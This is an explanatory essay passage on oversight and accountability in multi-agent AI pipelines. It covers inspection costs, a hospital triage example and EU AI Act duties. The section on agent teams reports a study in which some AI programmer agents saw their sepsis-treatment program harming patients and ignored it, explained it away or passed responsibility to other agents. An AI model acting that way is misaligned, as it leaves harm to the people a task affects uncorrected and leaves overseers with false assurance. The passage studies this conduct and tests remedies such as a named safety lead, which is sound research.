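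*VIDEE* (Lee, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a fixed pipeline. It divides a text analysis into steps and displays the input and output of each. Six graduate students, from beginners to experts, used it to find the main concepts in 100 research abstracts. The researchers had planted common errors in the pipeline and told the students to find and fix them. Many did so without help, by considering what each step should be working on. For example, a step that is supposed to name groups of documents has gone wrong if it names single documents. The paper does not report how many errors the students missed, and they too knew there were errors to find.

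The students also trusted the results more than those of systems such as ChatGPT. One explained that "because it has some step-by-step process, it looks more convincing". Lee and colleagues treat this as a benefit, but they did not measure whether the students trusted right results more than wrong ones. A pipeline that turned "machine check interrupt" into "machine check *" would show equally orderly steps.

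Agreement between agents can be misleading in the same way. In *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) review 21 articles and warn that clinicians may find it hard to challenge a conclusion that several agents seem to share. In a strict pipeline, such agreement is almost worthless as evidence because the explainer is designed to agree with the detector.

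A better experiment would give two groups the same mixture of right and wrong verdicts. One group would see only the explanations, and the other would see the output of every stage. The researchers would count how many wrong verdicts each group accepted and how many right ones it rejected. Without the second count, a display that made people suspicious of every verdict would look like a success.

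What a display shows probably matters more than how much it shows. Before building VIDEE, Lee and colleagues asked a coding agent to analyze 2,000 news articles. In one session the agent cut the combined text at a million characters, so its counts covered only 500 to 700 of the articles. A reader could study the report closely without discovering this, but would see it at once if the number of articles entering and leaving that step were shown beside it.

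### How long full inspection would take

The two records in the AGDebugger study contained 6,368 and 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a plausible speed for ordinary prose, they would take about 27 and 30 minutes to read. Participants in the first part of the study had 15 minutes, so they must have skimmed or skipped much of the text.

Records from a three-stage pipeline are shorter, but there are many more of them. Suppose a pipeline handles 500 cases a day and raises 25 alarms. Each case has an input of 300 words, a parsed record of 100, a verdict with reasons of 50 and an explanation of 100. These figures are invented, and the times below cover reading only, with nothing added for thought or comparison:

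| What a person reads each day | Words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage of every case | 275,000 | 19 hours |
| The explanation of every case | 50,000 | 3.5 hours |
| Every stage of the 25 alarms | 13,750 | 57 minutes |
| Every stage of the alarms and of 20 random "normal" cases | 24,750 | 1 hour 43 minutes |

Reading everything would take more than two full-time employees. Reading only the alarms is feasible but can never uncover a missed fault. The random sample can, though slowly. If 1% of the "normal" verdicts are wrong, a day's sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one error. Over 30 days the chance rises above 99%, though the reader must still recognize the error. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover that a pipeline has a recurring problem, but it gives little protection in any particular case.

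Xie and colleagues describe a more selective approach, in which the system requests human review when agents disagree, when their confidence is low or when an action carries a high clinical risk. The first two triggers would miss the errors that matter most here, because the later agents may all agree with high confidence after a bad parse.

Inspecting logs can take less time because parsers repeat the same mistakes. A person could read each of Drain's 376 Blue Gene/L templates once, next to three raw messages chosen to differ in the words the parser removed. At about 40 words per template, that is 15,000 words, or roughly an hour of reading. An engineer who saw "Machine check *" beside "machine check enable" and "machine check interrupt" would have a fair chance of noticing the problem. This works only for inputs that fall into a limited number of types, which hospital notes do not.

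### Agents that leave the checking to others

Since people can't read everything, builders may want the agents to watch for problems themselves. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents do this less when they share a task. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. The teams built software rather than passing cases through a pipeline, but each programmer had a narrow job within a larger system, as a parser or detector does.

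In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to choose a compromise. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. How a model behaves alone, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

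Another model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen that it was harming patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the harm and ignored it, explained it away or said that fixing it was another agent's job. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency when others are present.

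Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repair seem to explain most of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task. Single agents scored 24.1 points higher on average, but only 3.9 points higher after a statistical adjustment for these behaviors. On the recommender task, the same adjustment reduced the gap only from 12.4 to 10.4 points. The researchers did not control these behaviors directly, so even the sepsis result does not prove that the behaviors caused the gap. The model that labelled the transcripts also knew how each run had ended, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

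The researchers then tried to make teams behave more like single agents. In one version, the manager named one programmer as *safety lead*, responsible for the safety of the whole system and free to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out what the finished system had to do to be safe. The table gives the average gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points:

| Change | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
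|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead alone was very effective on the sepsis task but made no clear difference on the recommender. The combination was the most reliable. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems.

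Some of the improvement on sepsis comes from changed priorities rather than fixed mistakes. A program that treats every patient, at $4,000 each, catches every case, so a cautious team scores well on safety by spending more. The comparison between a named lead and shared responsibility is still useful to pipeline builders. Adding "watch for errors" to all three prompts may achieve less than making one agent responsible for running known faults through the whole pipeline, with the power to stop it when those faults are reported as "normal".

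### Tracing an error and answering for it

An agent given the role of safety lead is "responsible" only in the sense that its prompt assigns it a task. It can't compensate an injured patient or lose a license. *Traceability* means that someone can work out which component produced an error, while *accountability* means that a person or organization has to explain the result, correct it and bear the consequences. The pipelines that Barrak calls accountable are traceable, because they record which agent changed an answer, but they don't record which person or organization is accountable for the change.

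The difference is clearest when each stage comes from a different company. Suppose a hospital buys three products, a parser, a detector and an explainer, to help its emergency department decide whom to see first. A nurse writes, "Blood pressure not taken, cuff broken." The parser has no number to enter, so it leaves the field blank. The detector treats the blank as normal and gives the patient low priority, and the explainer writes that the patient's vital signs are normal. The patient has dangerously low blood pressure and waits for three hours.

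| Party | What it can say in its defense | What would help to settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Parser's supplier | The manual says that missing values are left blank | Whether it had agreed to flag them |
| Detector's supplier | The manual says that a blank means "nothing abnormal" | Whether it had tested records with missing values |
| Explainer's supplier | The explanation matched the record and the verdict | Whether its product was supposed to report gaps |
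| Hospital | Each product had passed its own tests | Whether anyone had tested the three together |
| Nurse on duty | The screen said that the vital signs were normal | Whether the nurse had the time and authority to overrule it |

A good trace would reveal the technical problem within minutes. Either a parser that wrote "not measured" or a detector that rejected blanks would have prevented the harm, so the counterfactual test would not identify a single component as the cause. Both products worked as documented, and the fault lies in the connection between them. Whether the hospital or a supplier was responsible for that connection depends on contracts and law, which a trace does not contain.

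Xie and colleagues describe this as a "responsibility gap", in which a patient suffers harm and no single party is clearly at fault. They also cite work by Yousefi and colleagues, who found that people working with confident AI agents credited the system with successes but blamed themselves for failures. The nurse might therefore accept blame for an error that was impossible to catch from the screen. The review synthesizes other people's arguments (eight of its 21 articles are themselves reviews), so it shows that specialists worry about the problem, but not how often it leaves patients without redress.

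One remedy in the review is a detailed audit trail. For each decision, it would record the agent's identity and role, its input, output and confidence, which agent used the output next, and whether a person overruled it. The list is sensible, and the record of which agent used the output next would expose the misread blank. But Xie and colleagues go too far when they say that such a trail lets investigators attribute any harmful decision to the responsible agent. Even with complete traces, the attribution methods tested so far often select the wrong step, and the misread blank did not come from a single wrong step.

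Another proposal is to divide liability in advance. Suppliers would be liable for technical accuracy within stated limits, and clinicians would still make the final clinical judgment. In the example, this would leave the central question open, since each supplier was accurate within its own limits. A contract for a pipeline also has to specify who tests the handoffs.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

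The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main duties on *high-risk* systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage, and safety components of certain regulated products listed in Annex I. An ordinary server-log monitor would usually fall outside both groups, and a program that screens 3D-printer files for poor print quality probably would too. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, systems used only for aspects of quality control unrelated to safety are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

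For a high-risk system, the Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A hospital that assembled its own triage pipeline from three products could be both. These are the duties most relevant to records, oversight and explanation:

| Article | Duty | Would a record of every stage satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
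| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically, including those that help to identify risks and monitor its operation | Probably, if it is automatic and covers those events |
| 19 and 26 | Provider and deployer must keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months | Yes, if they keep it that long |
| 14 | The design must let people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | No, because a record gives nobody the means to intervene |
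| 26 | The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | No |
| 86 | The deployer must give a person seriously affected by a decision a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No, but it would supply much of the material |

A system that makes a single call could also comply with Article 12, which does not specifically require a record of each stage's output. Splitting the work into stages may make a log more useful, but a builder should not present it as a legal requirement or as proof of compliance. Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The comments about VIDEE suggest that a display of orderly steps could strengthen that tendency.

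Article 86 covers most of the uses in Annex III, but not safety components of critical infrastructure. The deployer has the duty to explain, as agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, and the provider has to supply the information the deployer needs. The hospital could not just hand over the explainer's paragraph, because "vital signs are normal" is false. It would have to explain that the system had treated a missing measurement as a normal one, and what part the system's verdict played in the staff's decision. A faithful explanation from the explainer and a stored copy of the nurse's note would make this much easier.

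Article 25 of the Act, as amended, requires the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a component to specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will receive. The amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Each agreement is between the provider and one supplier, so the parser's supplier need not explain the parser's blanks to the detector's supplier, and the provider has to notice that the two products disagree.

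Most of these duties do not apply yet. The amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules on logging, oversight and supply agreements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital that installed its triage pipeline in 2026 and did not change the design might never have to comply.

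It is less clear whether the right to an explanation in Article 86 already applies. Article 86 is outside Chapter III of the Act, which contains the postponed rules, and the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says that the delay is limited to that chapter. The amended *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so the right appears to apply already. However, the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are in Chapter III and do not yet apply, and the exemption for older systems refers to the whole Act. A hospital could argue on either ground that it owes no explanation before December 2027, and a patient could reply that the legislators postponed only Chapter III.
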